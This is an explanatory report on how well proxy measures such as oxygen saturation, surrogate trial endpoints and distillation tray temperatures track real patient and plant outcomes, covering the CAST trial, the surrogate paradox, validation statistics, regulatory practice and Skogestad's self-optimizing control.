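# Proxy outcome measures in automated clinical and industrial control: how well they track patient and plant outcomes

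## What is a proxy outcome measure, and why do automated systems rely on one?

A proxy outcome measure is a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome, a result that people care about but cannot observe in time, at reasonable cost, or at all. For a patient, the outcome might be survival or being able to see and walk; for a chemical plant, it might be profit, product quality, low emissions or the absence of accidents. The proxy is usually something an instrument can read. Blood oxygen saturation is a proxy for the health of a newborn on a ventilator, and the temperature partway up a distillation column is a proxy for the purity of the column's product. Machines now act on both readings around the clock, and the ventilator does not measure the newborn's outcome.

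In clinical trials, a proxy that researchers use to judge a treatment in place of how patients feel, function or survive is called a surrogate endpoint. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2023) list "proxy" among the term's synonyms in *A framework for the definition and interpretation*. The line between proxy and outcome is not always clear. In trials of new Alzheimer's drugs, the amount of amyloid protein in the brain is clearly a proxy. A score of cognitive impairment looks like an outcome, since patients can notice the impairment themselves, but it also stands in for later outcomes such as disability that requires institutional care. When Ciani and colleagues asked clinicians, patients, regulators and others to classify such in-between measures, the respondents reached no consensus, though patients seemed more willing than clinicians to call them surrogates. The same measurement can therefore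 be an outcome for one purpose and a proxy for another.

### Two feedback loops

A controller is an automated system that reads measurements and chooses actions, or recommends them to an operator or clinician. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the equipment into sensors, a controller, and actuators such as valves and motors. The actuators change the process, the sensors measure it again, and the loop repeats. The measurement that the controller holds steady is the controlled variable, and its target value is the setpoint.

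Most infants born before 28 weeks of pregnancy need extra oxygen, and the right amount keeps changing because their breathing is irregular. Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*, link dips in blood oxygen with death and later disability. They link excess oxygen with chronic lung disease and with retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye that can blind. Nurses traditionally turn the oxygen up and down by hand. An automated ventilator does it roughly like this:

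1. A pulse oximeter, a probe that shines light through the skin, estimates oxygen saturation: the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen.
2. The controller subtracts the setpoint from the reading. If the target band is 90–94% and the setpoint is its middle, 92%, a reading of 86% gives an error $e$ of −6.
3. The controller converts the error into a change in the oxygen concentration, $\Delta F$.
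4. A motorised blender mixes air and oxygen to the new concentration.
5. The infant breathes the mixture, the saturation moves after half a minute or so, and the oximeter reads it again.

The conversion in step 3 often follows a formula that factories have used for decades, proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control:

$$\Delta F = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three constants are negative because a saturation below the setpoint requires more oxygen. With an invented $K_p$ of −1, the proportional term alone adds 6 percentage points of oxygen for the 6-point shortfall, for example from 30% to 36%. The integral term keeps adding oxygen while the shortfall lasts, and the derivative term reduces it once the saturation starts to climb. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* (Nair, Loganathan and colleagues, 2022) describes this design alongside controllers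 that follow fixed rules and others that adapt to a model of the infant's physiology.

Automated control works well for keeping a measurement within a target band. In *Automated control of oxygen titration in preterm infants on non-invasive respiratory support*, Dargaville, Marshall and colleagues (2021) compared 24 hours of automated control with the 12 hours of manual control before and after it, making 60 such comparisons in 35 infants. Median time in range, the share of time that oxygen saturation stayed within its target band, was 58% under manual control and 81% under automated control. During automated control, staff adjusted the oxygen manually about once every nine hours.

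The oximeter reading is the controller's only information about the infant. When the signal drops out, the device in *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* switches to a preset oxygen level. Nair and colleagues cite a survey of British neonatal units in which two respondents reported that a slipped probe can cause an unnecessary increase in oxygen. If saturation falls because the infant has stopped breathing, the controller supplies more oxygen, although the infant may need somebody to stimulate it.

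The plant counterpart is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat at the bottom drives vapour upwards, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and some of that liquid (the reflux) runs down over a stack of trays. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The operator wants a certain composition at each end, perhaps 99% purity, but temperature is quicker to measure than composition.

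For a mixture of two components at constant pressure, temperature is nearly as good as a direct measurement of composition. *Temperature Cascade Control of Distillation Columns* (Wolff and Skogestad, 1996) gives the relation for small changes as $\Delta T = K\,\Delta x$, where $x$ is the fraction of the lighter component on a tray and the size of $K$ is roughly the difference between the two boiling points. In the paper's example, $K$ is −13.5, so one percentage point more of the lighter component cools the tray by about 0.14 °C. A sensor measures the temperature on the eighth tray from the top. If the tray is too warm, too much of the heavier component has risen to it, and the controller increases the reflux until the tray cools to its setpoint.

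In a slower loop on top of this one, an analyser measures the product's actual composition, and a second controller uses that reading to adjust the temperature setpoint. Darby (2021), in *Improved Distillation Composition Control*, calls this cascade arrangement the traditional way to control a column's product. In simulations where composition readings arrived six minutes late, Wolff and Skogestad found that adding the fast temperature loop gave much better control of the top product and a smaller improvement at the bottom. Engineers still use temperature as a proxy. *Control and Estimation Co-Design via Envelope-Theorem Gradients* (2026), for example, treats the choice of trays for temperature sensors as part of designing the controller.

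The two loops look alike, but in the column a measurement of product quality comes back within minutes and corrects the proxy's setpoint. Nobody can build that outer loop for the infant, because no analyser can determine, ten minutes after a change in oxygen, whether the child will be able to see at the age of two.

### Why the outcome cannot drive the controller

The outcome comes too late to guide the controller. An oxygen controller may act every second. The FiO2-C trial, a large trial of these controllers that Maiwald and colleagues planned, assessed death, lung disease and bowel disease at 36 weeks from the start of the pregnancy, and disability at 24 months. An infant born at 26 weeks reaches the earlier assessment about six million seconds later, and a bad result doesn't show which adjustments did harm. In a distillation column the outcome arrives sooner, but still too late. A change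 at the top must pass down through the trays, and Lipták notes in *Distillation Control & Optimization* that each tray adds its own lag. The chromatograph, the usual composition analyser, needs a few more minutes per sample. The overall lag in a composition reading is typically ten to twenty minutes, and the disturbance continues during that time.

Some outcomes are also too rare to guide a control system. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) reported the results of FiO2-C in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*. Necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, affected 5% of infants under automated control and 7% under manual control. Most infants never develop it, so a feedback loop would have no event to respond to. Major plant accidents are rarer still. A plant may run for its whole working life without an explosion, and its accident count is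 zero on nearly every day even if it is unsafe.

Measuring the true outcome is also expensive. To assess children's development at age two, the FiO2-C protocol called for a standard developmental test and examiners who did not know which treatment each child had received. The planners wanted 2,340 infants from about 75 hospitals, but after more than five years they had 1,082 from 32 units and stopped because recruitment was poor. In plants, direct measurement costs less, but the expense recurs at every column. *Control of Kaibel Distillation Column by Estimated Compositions From Temperature Measurements* describes direct composition measurements as expensive, delayed and not very reliable, and temperature measurements as robust, fast and cheap.

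The last obstacle is that outcomes have many causes besides the controller. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that only 25–50% of deaths and serious complications were connected with swings in oxygen. Even a perfect oxygen controller would not prevent the rest, and a controller that treated each death as evidence against its last action would mostly be learning from noise. For the column, the outside disturbances Lipták lists include feed rate and composition, steam pressure, coolant temperature and rain, and profit also depends on market prices.

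A proxy such as saturation or tray temperature avoids all of these problems. It responds to the actuator within minutes, it always has a value, its sensor is cheap, and few other things affect it as strongly. These properties make it easy to control, but they don't make it the right thing to control.

### Where a proxy enters

In both loops above, the proxy is the controlled variable, the number with a setpoint. Proxies can also enter a control loop in three other ways that are easier to overlook.

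Some controllers have no setpoint and instead learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as how much fluid to give a patient in a given condition or how fast to run a fan at a given outdoor temperature. Training favours actions that lead to a higher reward, a number that the designers define and the computer calculates. The reward is often a proxy because it has to be available during training. For example, a designer might award points whenever a patient's organ-failure score falls or a cooling plant uses less electricity.

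A proxy can also enter as a label, the recorded quantity that engineers train a predictive model to reproduce. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) concerns a refinery column whose feed contains nine hydrocarbons, too many for one temperature to settle the composition. The remedy is a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from ones that are easy to measure. Here the estimate of the impurity in the bottom product is a weighted sum,

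$$\hat{y} = m_1a_1 + m_2a_2 + \dots + m_na_n,$$

in which the $a$'s are plant measurements such as pressures and temperatures, or quantities derived from them, and training chooses the weights $m$ so that the estimates match the impurity on record. That label is close to the outcome. A hospital that wants to predict who is ill, and trains a model on who ran up large bills, has chosen one that is further away.

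Finally, people can use a proxy to judge the system afterwards. Organisations call such a number a key performance indicator (KPI). Examples include energy per tonne of product and average length of hospital stay. Researchers also judge systems by proxies. Of the 17 studies of automated oxygen control that Nair and colleagues tabulate, 16 had time in range as their primary outcome, and none lasted longer than 48 hours. The researchers were judging the controllers by oxygen saturation, the same measurement the controllers used to adjust the oxygen. Such a test can show that a controller regulates saturation badly, but it cannot show that saturation was the wrong target.

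One system can use proxies at several of these points. A refinery might train a soft sensor on laboratory records, hold the sensor's estimate at a setpoint, and reward the shift manager for low energy use. Each of these measures can diverge from what the refinery wants for a different reason.

### Two links that can fail

Two links connect the controller to the outcome. The controller-to-proxy link holds if the machine keeps the number where its designers intended, and the proxy-to-outcome link holds if keeping it there benefits the patient or the plant. This report is about the proxy-to-outcome link. Control engineers know a great deal about the controller-to-proxy link and can check it within hours.

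The sample-size calculation for FiO2-C covers both links, from controller to proxy and from proxy to outcome. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that automation would cut the burden of severely low and high oxygen by 25–50%, and that 25–50% of the bad outcomes depended on such episodes. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 6–25% reduction in bad outcomes, so even on fairly hopeful assumptions, a large gain in the proxy produces only a modest gain in the outcome. They planned to detect a relative reduction of at least 12.5%, from 50% to about 44%, which required 1,110 infants in each group.

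The evidence that automated controllers improve the proxy is strong. A systematic review of 13 studies, summarised by Nair and colleagues, found that automation added about 18 percentage points to time in range when the saturation band was 90–95%. The trial by Franz and colleagues detected no corresponding improvement in outcomes. Death or a serious complication occurred in 39% of infants under automated control and 41% under manual control (adjusted odds ratio 0.90, 97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24). The trial included fewer than half the intended infants, and the interval is wide enough to include the benefit the planners hoped for, so the result does not prove that better saturation control is useless. It does mean that the benefit to infants cannot be inferred from time in range.

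How well a proxy tracks the outcome also depends on the setpoint. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* describes trials that compared an oxygen saturation band of 85–89% with one of 91–95%. In the SUPPORT trial, the lower band led to less severe eye disease among survivors but more deaths before discharge. In combined analyses from the BOOST II trials, the risk of death by the age of two was 1.45 times as high in the lower band. A controller set to 87% could therefore achieve an excellent time in range and still result in more infant deaths than a less precise controller set to 93%.

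Columns have a milder version of the problem. Lipták accepts temperature as a measure of composition only while the pressure and feed composition stay constant. If either drifts, the temperature loop still holds its setpoint to within a fraction of a degree, but the product's purity changes. Optimizing a proxy aggressively can itself weaken the proxy's link to the outcome, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

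## When can a clinical measurement stand in for a patient outcome?

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats called ventricular premature beats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

CAST recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six abnormal beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable heart recorder to check whether the beats went away. By the end of March 1989, CAST had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs had worked in 1,727 (75%). The investigators randomly assigned only those patients to active drug or placebo for the main comparison. The trial had therefore established that a drug could control each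 patient's abnormal beats, the proxy, before the comparison began.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. In the final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

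A second trial, CAST-II, continued to test moricizine. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

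The drugs in CAST must have done something harmful, though the investigators could not establish what. If the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart and never a cause of death, that would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not the extra deaths. The beats failed as a proxy for what these drugs did to patients, but CAST tested only particular drugs, so it does not prove that suppressing the beats by some other means would be useless.

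### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use the arrhythmia drugs as their main example. It doesn't take unusual numbers to produce one. Suppose that a hospital has two kinds of patient, and that survival depends on which kind a patient is and not on the proxy:

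| | Share of patients | Proxy is good in | Survival, whatever the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Frail | 50% | 40% | 70% |

Of every 1,000 patients, 600 have a good proxy (400 robust and 200 frail), and 520 of those survive, or 86.7%. The other 400 have a bad proxy (100 robust and 300 frail), and 305 of those survive, or 76.3%. In the hospital's records, survival is therefore about ten percentage points higher among patients with a good proxy, and frailty accounts for the whole difference.

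The hospital now installs a controller that makes the proxy good in 95% of patients of both kinds. Its actions also cost every patient 3 percentage points of survival, perhaps through side effects of the extra drug it gives. An analyst who trusts the records would predict survival of

$$0.95\times 86.7\% + 0.05\times 76.3\% \approx 86.1\%,$$

up from 82.5% before. In fact survival falls to 79.5%. The analyst expected 36 more survivors per 1,000 patients and the hospital has 30 fewer.

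Without the side effect, survival would have stayed at 82.5%. So the correlation alone can make a useless controller look valuable, but the controller is dangerous only if it also causes harm in some other way. Adjusting for frailty would have helped if frailty had been recorded. More records would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading ten-point gap.

A correlation across patients doesn't show that changing the proxy changes the outcome, but companies still offer such correlations as evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes a British appraisal of a cancer treatment in which the surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning no living tumour remains in the tissue surgeons remove. Patients with a complete response had about half the death rate of patients without one (hazard ratio 0.49). However, patients with milder disease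 may both respond more easily and live longer, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference, if any, the response itself caused.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The second is whether something else, such as frailty, might cause the association between surrogate and outcome. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. The invented hospital has the first two problems. As an example of the third, a drug could improve the surrogate in 90 patients out of 100, none of whom were in danger, and worsen it in the 10 whose lives depend on it, so that people die even though the surrogate improves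 on average. Nobody can answer these questions from the surrogate data alone, and the answers rest partly on judgement.

### Statistical tests of a surrogate

In the formal tests, $Z$ is the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for control), $S$ is the surrogate and $T$ is the outcome.

**Prentice's criteria.** In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice required that a test for an effect of treatment on $S$ should also be a valid test for an effect on $T$. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the conditions he derived for outcomes such as death that happen at some time $t$. With $\lambda_T$ as the momentary risk of the event, the two main ones are

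$$\lambda_T(t\mid S(t))\neq\lambda_T(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_T(t\mid S(t),Z)=\lambda_T(t\mid S(t)).$$

The first condition is that the surrogate must predict the outcome. The second, which is much more demanding, is that once the surrogate's history is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must give no further information about the outcome. A further condition is that a treatment effect on $S$ must lead to some effect on the average risk of $T$. The invented controller fails the second condition because, among patients with a good proxy value, survival is 86.7% without the controller and 79.5% with it.

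Almost no real surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect. Showing that one does is also hard, because a trial that detects no remaining effect may have been too small. Passing the test also does not establish causation. Treatment is randomized, but the surrogate is measured afterwards, and *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of surrogate and outcome. Because of these common causes, comparing patients who happen to have the same $S$ is different from running an experiment that sets $S$.

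Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin tried to fix this problem in 2002 by requiring that treatment make no difference to the outcome among patients whose surrogate would be the same under either treatment. The idea is sound, but each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers observe one value of the surrogate and have to rely on assumptions to fill in the other.

**Proportion of treatment effect explained.** A softer test asks how much of the effect the surrogate captures. *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners* (2025) gives the formula

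$$R_S = 1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{res}}}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total effect of treatment on the outcome and $\Delta_{\text{res}}$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the change in the surrogate. If a drug raises survival by 4 points and 1 point remains after adjustment, the surrogate explains 75% of the effect.

Despite its name, $R_S$ need not lie between 0 and 1. If a drug adds 3 points of survival through the surrogate and subtracts 2 through a side effect, the total effect is +1, the residual effect is −2, and $R_S$ is 3, so the surrogate "explains" 300% of the benefit. When the total effect is close to zero, small errors in the data can change the ratio greatly. Common causes of the surrogate and the outcome can also bias the adjustment. For the invented controller, $R_S$ is correctly 0, but computing it requires a trial that recorded survival.

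**The meta-analytic approach.** Marc Buyse and colleagues (2000) proposed looking across many randomised trials instead of inside one. Let $\alpha_i$ be the effect of treatment on the surrogate in trial $i$, and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome. There are then two separate measures of association:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}}=\frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}},\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\beta\mid\alpha)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta)}.$$

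The patient-level $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after removing differences between trials and treatments (the $\sigma$'s are the variances and covariance of what is left). The trial-level $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, here in its simplest form, is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the surrogate account for. Each trial can be plotted as a dot, with its effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the dots lie close to a line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

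A surrogate can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing, is a common surrogate in cancer trials. Its trial-level association with overall survival is usually weak or moderate, according to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*. The association also varies by disease. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, describes it as highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer and of little validity in breast cancer. Regulators used progression-free survival to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer, and later trials found no gain in survival.

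Trial-level evidence is the best of the three because every data point comes from a randomised comparison, but the paradox can still occur. Suppose that earlier treatments changed survival by +1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between trials, and that $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.8, which most people would call strong. If a new treatment has an average effect on the surrogate, the best prediction is a 1-point gain in survival, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{1-0.8}\approx 0.9$ points. Assuming the effects follow a normal distribution, there is about a 13% chance that the treatment lowers survival. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain more generally that the risk depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation, so a large enough benefit can be safe even when the correlation is low. This is the reason for calculating the surrogate threshold effect,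 which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better surrogate value must go with a better outcome in both the treated and untreated groups, treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients at every value of the surrogate. The invented controller breaks the last condition, which nobody can check without outcome data from treated patients.

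### What regulators and assessment bodies accept

Depending on the definition, between 20% and 80% of published trials use a surrogate as their primary measure, by the estimate that Ciani and colleagues cite. Some standard for accepting one is therefore necessary, and in 2026 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published its recommendations. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, describe three levels of evidence that most organisations recognise:

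- Level 1: across several randomised trials, the treatment effect on the surrogate reliably predicts the treatment effect on the outcome.
- Level 2: surrogate and outcome are associated among individual patients.
- Level 3: the biology makes the relationship plausible.

Biological plausibility is necessary but far from sufficient. Before CAST, premature beats had level 3 evidence, since it was reasonable to think that an irregular heart might stop, and level 2 evidence, since patients with more of them died more often, but no level 1 evidence. Trial protocols still differ in the level of evidence they give for their surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* contrasts a protocol that justified pulse wave velocity (a measure of stiff arteries) by its correlation with heart disease with another that justified systolic blood pressure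 by a meta-analysis of randomised trials.

The bodies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for disagree about how strong the association must be. Only Germany's IQWiG sets a numeric threshold, a minimum that the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval must reach. According to technical guidance for Britain's NICE, a threshold may be unnecessary, and assessors should look at the predicted effect on the outcome and its uncertainty. NICE's approach makes more sense for deciding about one treatment, because even with a correlation of 0.9 there can be a real chance of harm when the expected benefit is small. A threshold is easier to enforce, though, and harder for a manufacturer to dispute. The task force found no consensus on methods or criteria and urged the agencies to agree on a common set.

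The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts surrogate measurements at two levels of evidence. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, after which the company is supposed to run a trial that confirms the benefit. About 60% of the new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved over two decades were approved on the basis of surrogates. In 2021, the FDA gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid in the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

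FDA acceptance is not good evidence that a surrogate has passed a level 1 test. In 2024 Joshua Wallach and colleagues reviewed 37 surrogates on the FDA's list for chronic diseases other than cancer. Emory University's summary of the work reports that 22 of them (59%) had no published meta-analysis of their association with any clinical outcome. Of the 15 that had one, only 3 showed consistently strong associations, according to the Institute for Progress. So 34 of the 37 lacked consistently strong published evidence of this kind, although a missing meta-analysis doesn't make a surrogate bad.

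### When surrogates work

Refusing all surrogates would also lead to deaths, because patients would wait years longer for drugs that work. HIV is the strongest case for using surrogates. An untreated infection can take many years to progress to AIDS, whereas viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood, responds to treatment within weeks. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the epidemic, so that patients would not have to wait for survival data. Viral load has since proved reliable across several classes of antiviral drug because, unlike premature heartbeats, it is closely tied to the cause of the disease. The drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come through lowering viral load.

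Speed also affects which drugs companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study estimating that cutting a year from the time to market raises research investment by 7–23%. When trials must measure survival, companies favour drugs for cancers that kill quickly, because those trials finish sooner.

Good validation can take years even when the data already exist. In 2013, researchers began working to qualify bone mineral density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, using data from trials that others had already run. The FDA qualified it in December 2025. Few measurements that a hospital might use in an automated controller have comparable evidence to support them.

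### From a drug to an algorithm

NICE, the Australian pharmaceutical benefits committee and the European coordination group all advise against applying even a well-validated surrogate relationship to other treatments or populations. Bujkiewicz and colleagues add that the relationship can also depend on the comparison, and may hold when a treatment is compared with placebo but not when it is compared with another active drug.

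A simple equation shows where the difficulty lies. Write the effect of a treatment on the outcome as

$$\beta = \gamma\,\alpha + \delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is its effect on the proxy, $\gamma$ is the benefit per unit of improvement in the proxy, and $\delta$ is everything else that the treatment does to the patient. Trials of one drug class measure $\gamma$ together with the $\delta$ typical of that class. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol, but they also reduce inflammation and stabilise the deposits in arteries, so the survival benefit in statin trials is not all due to cholesterol. A different drug that lowers cholesterol equally may lack those extra benefits or have harms of its own. In the invented hospital $\gamma$ was zero and $\delta$ was −3 points.

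An algorithm that doses a familiar drug has a new $\delta$. It may give more of the drug in total, change the dose more abruptly, or combine it with other drugs in ways that no clinician in the earlier trials did. Staff may also visit the bedside less often once a machine adjusts the dose. $\gamma$ can also change if the algorithm moves the proxy further than any trial did. Evidence that lowering a very high reading helps is not evidence about lowering a normal one, which matters for blood pressure and glucose targets. A learning system that searches for whatever moves the proxy most can also fail in other ways.

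If a controller follows the same dosing rules as the nurses in the original trials, only more punctually, most of the old evidence probably applies. Statistical models can also borrow information from related treatments without assuming that the treatments are identical, but the task force notes that these models need a fairly large number of trials from at least three groups of treatments. For bedside controllers, that would mean many randomised trials, each long enough to record patient outcomes. The entire FiO2-C trial of automated oxygen control supplies only one data point for comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome.

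## When can a plant measurement stand in for profit, quality or emissions?

The owner of a chemical plant can usually express the outcome as the value of the products minus the cost of feed and energy. An engineer can use a model of the plant to predict that figure for conditions that have not occurred yet, and so calculate how well a proxy tracks it before anyone relies on the proxy. The CAST investigators had no such model for patients, so they had to test their proxy by counting deaths.

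Much of the theory comes from Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian chemical engineer, who calls it self-optimizing control. Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, starts from a cost $J(u,d)$. Here $u$ stands for the inputs that operators can adjust, such as heating and flow rates, and $d$ for disturbances that they cannot, such as the composition of the feed. If the aim is profit, $J$ is profit with a minus sign. Each disturbance has a lowest attainable cost, $J_{\text{opt}}(d)$, and the loss is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds it:

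$$L = J(u,d) - J_{\text{opt}}(d).$$

A controlled variable is self-optimizing if holding it at a constant setpoint keeps the loss acceptable despite disturbances. Someone must decide how much loss is acceptable. Skogestad, for example, allows a loss of 4 cents a minute, or about 20,000 dollars a year, for a column that separates propylene from propane and earns about 4.50 dollars a minute.

Some plants also use real-time optimization, in which a computer recalculates the best setpoints, but it may run only once an hour or once a day, after the plant has settled. When disturbances come faster than that, the plant loses money while it waits for new setpoints, as *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A good controlled variable limits this loss.

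Skogestad (2004), in *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, explains the idea with a marathon runner. The outcome is the finishing time, the input is effort, and hills are a disturbance. A runner who tries to hold a constant speed works too hard on the climbs and may not manage them at all. A runner who holds a constant heart rate slows down uphill without calculating anything. Heart rate is therefore the better variable to hold constant, even though speed is closer to the outcome, since finishing time is distance divided by average speed.

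Skogestad treats business KPIs as controlled variables too. His examples include energy use, number of employees and research spending, each per unit produced. He advises managers to hold such a KPI at a good value, typically one seen at successful competitors, rather than minimise it. Cutting research spending per unit to zero, for example, would minimise that KPI but soon leave the company with no new products to sell.

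### Active constraints

Plants often run most profitably with some variables held at their limits. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an active constraint as one that the plant should keep at its limiting value to run at the economic optimum under present conditions. Holding these limits usually matters most for profit, so engineers assign inputs to them first.

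In the propylene column, the product must be at least 99.5% pure. Extra purity takes more energy and adds no revenue, so the best purity is exactly 99.5%, whatever the feed. Skogestad notes in *Work on self-optimizing control* that staying on the safe side of a limit, called back-off, causes a loss. At 99.6% purity, the column loses about 9 cents a minute, more than twice the allowed loss.

Emissions often enter the calculation as a constraint. If the law caps sulphur dioxide and cleaning the gas costs money, the cheapest legal option is to emit just under the cap, leaving a margin for measurement error. A less accurate measurement requires a wider margin, which raises the hourly cost of cleaning.

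The set of active constraints can change with conditions. Skogestad's example is a cow barn with one fan, which normally runs at 50%. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a cold day with many cows, these limits conflict, because more ventilation removes carbon dioxide but also cools the barn. Each limit has its own controller, and selectors pass on the higher or lower of the fan speeds the controllers calculate. The last selector in the chain has priority, and someone has to choose which limit that selector protects. Skogestad chooses carbon dioxide, so the barn may drop below 5 °C to keep the air fit to breathe.

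An input that the active constraints leave free has an optimum inside its range that shifts with disturbances. Choosing which variable to control is difficult for such an input, and a poor choice can be expensive. The propylene column has one such input. If the share of propylene in its feed falls from 65% to 50%, holding the ratio of top product to feed at its old optimum of 0.64 would require drawing off more propylene than enters the column, which is impossible. If the controller holds the ratio of reflux to feed instead, the loss is less than a tenth of a cent a minute.

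### Sensitivity and noise

Skogestad lists four requirements for a controlled variable. Its optimal value should barely change when disturbances occur, and the variable itself should be easy to measure and control accurately and should respond strongly to the inputs. If there are several controlled variables, they should not be closely correlated.

A toy problem shows how these requirements can conflict. The cost is $J=(u-d)^2$, so the best input $u$ equals the disturbance $d$, and the lowest cost is zero. The disturbance and the measurement noise $n$ each range from −1 to 1. The controller has no reading of $d$. It is given one of three measurements and adjusts $u$ until that measurement reads zero.

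| Measurement held at zero | Resulting input $u$ | Worst loss without noise | Worst loss without disturbance | Worst loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1(u-d)+n$ | $d-10n$ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $20u+n$ | $-0.05n$ | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.10 |
| $10u-5d+n$ | $0.5d-0.1n$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the input misses its best value by $u-d=-0.5d-0.1n$. That is at most 0.6 in size, and $0.6^2=0.36$.

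The first measurement has the advantage that its optimal value is zero whatever the disturbance. But it changes by only 0.1 when the input changes by 1, so a noise of 1 makes the controller move the input by 10, which produces a loss of 100. The second responds strongly to the input but does not respond to the disturbance. The third is mediocre in both respects but has the smallest worst-case loss.

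The temperature at the very top of a distillation column is the one most directly tied to the product. But by the formula in Wolff and Skogestad's example, raising purity from 99.5% to 99.6% would cool the top by only about 0.014 °C, far less than the error of an ordinary plant thermometer. Engineers therefore usually control a temperature further from the end of the column.

Even a direct measurement of the outcome can be a bad controlled variable. Skogestad considers a reactor in which a raw material A turns into the product B, and B then turns into an unwanted substance C. As the material stays longer in the reactor, the concentration of B rises to a peak, then falls once B is converted to C faster than it is produced. At the peak, a small change in the input hardly affects the reading, and a reading below the peak does not show which way to adjust. The height of the peak also depends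 on the feed. It is normally 20% but falls to 15% when the feed contains less A, and a controller with a setpoint of 20% then keeps adjusting the input to reach a concentration that the reactor cannot produce. The loss may not grow large enough to give a warning before this happens.

Holding the residence time (the average time material spends in the reactor) constant works much better, with an average loss of 0.10 percentage points of B over the disturbances Skogestad tried. But if the feed contains some B in place of C, that average loss rises to 0.81, and holding the concentration of A constant becomes the best choice, with an average loss of 0.18. Skogestad found no easy physical explanation for the reversal and recommends calculating the loss instead of relying on intuition.

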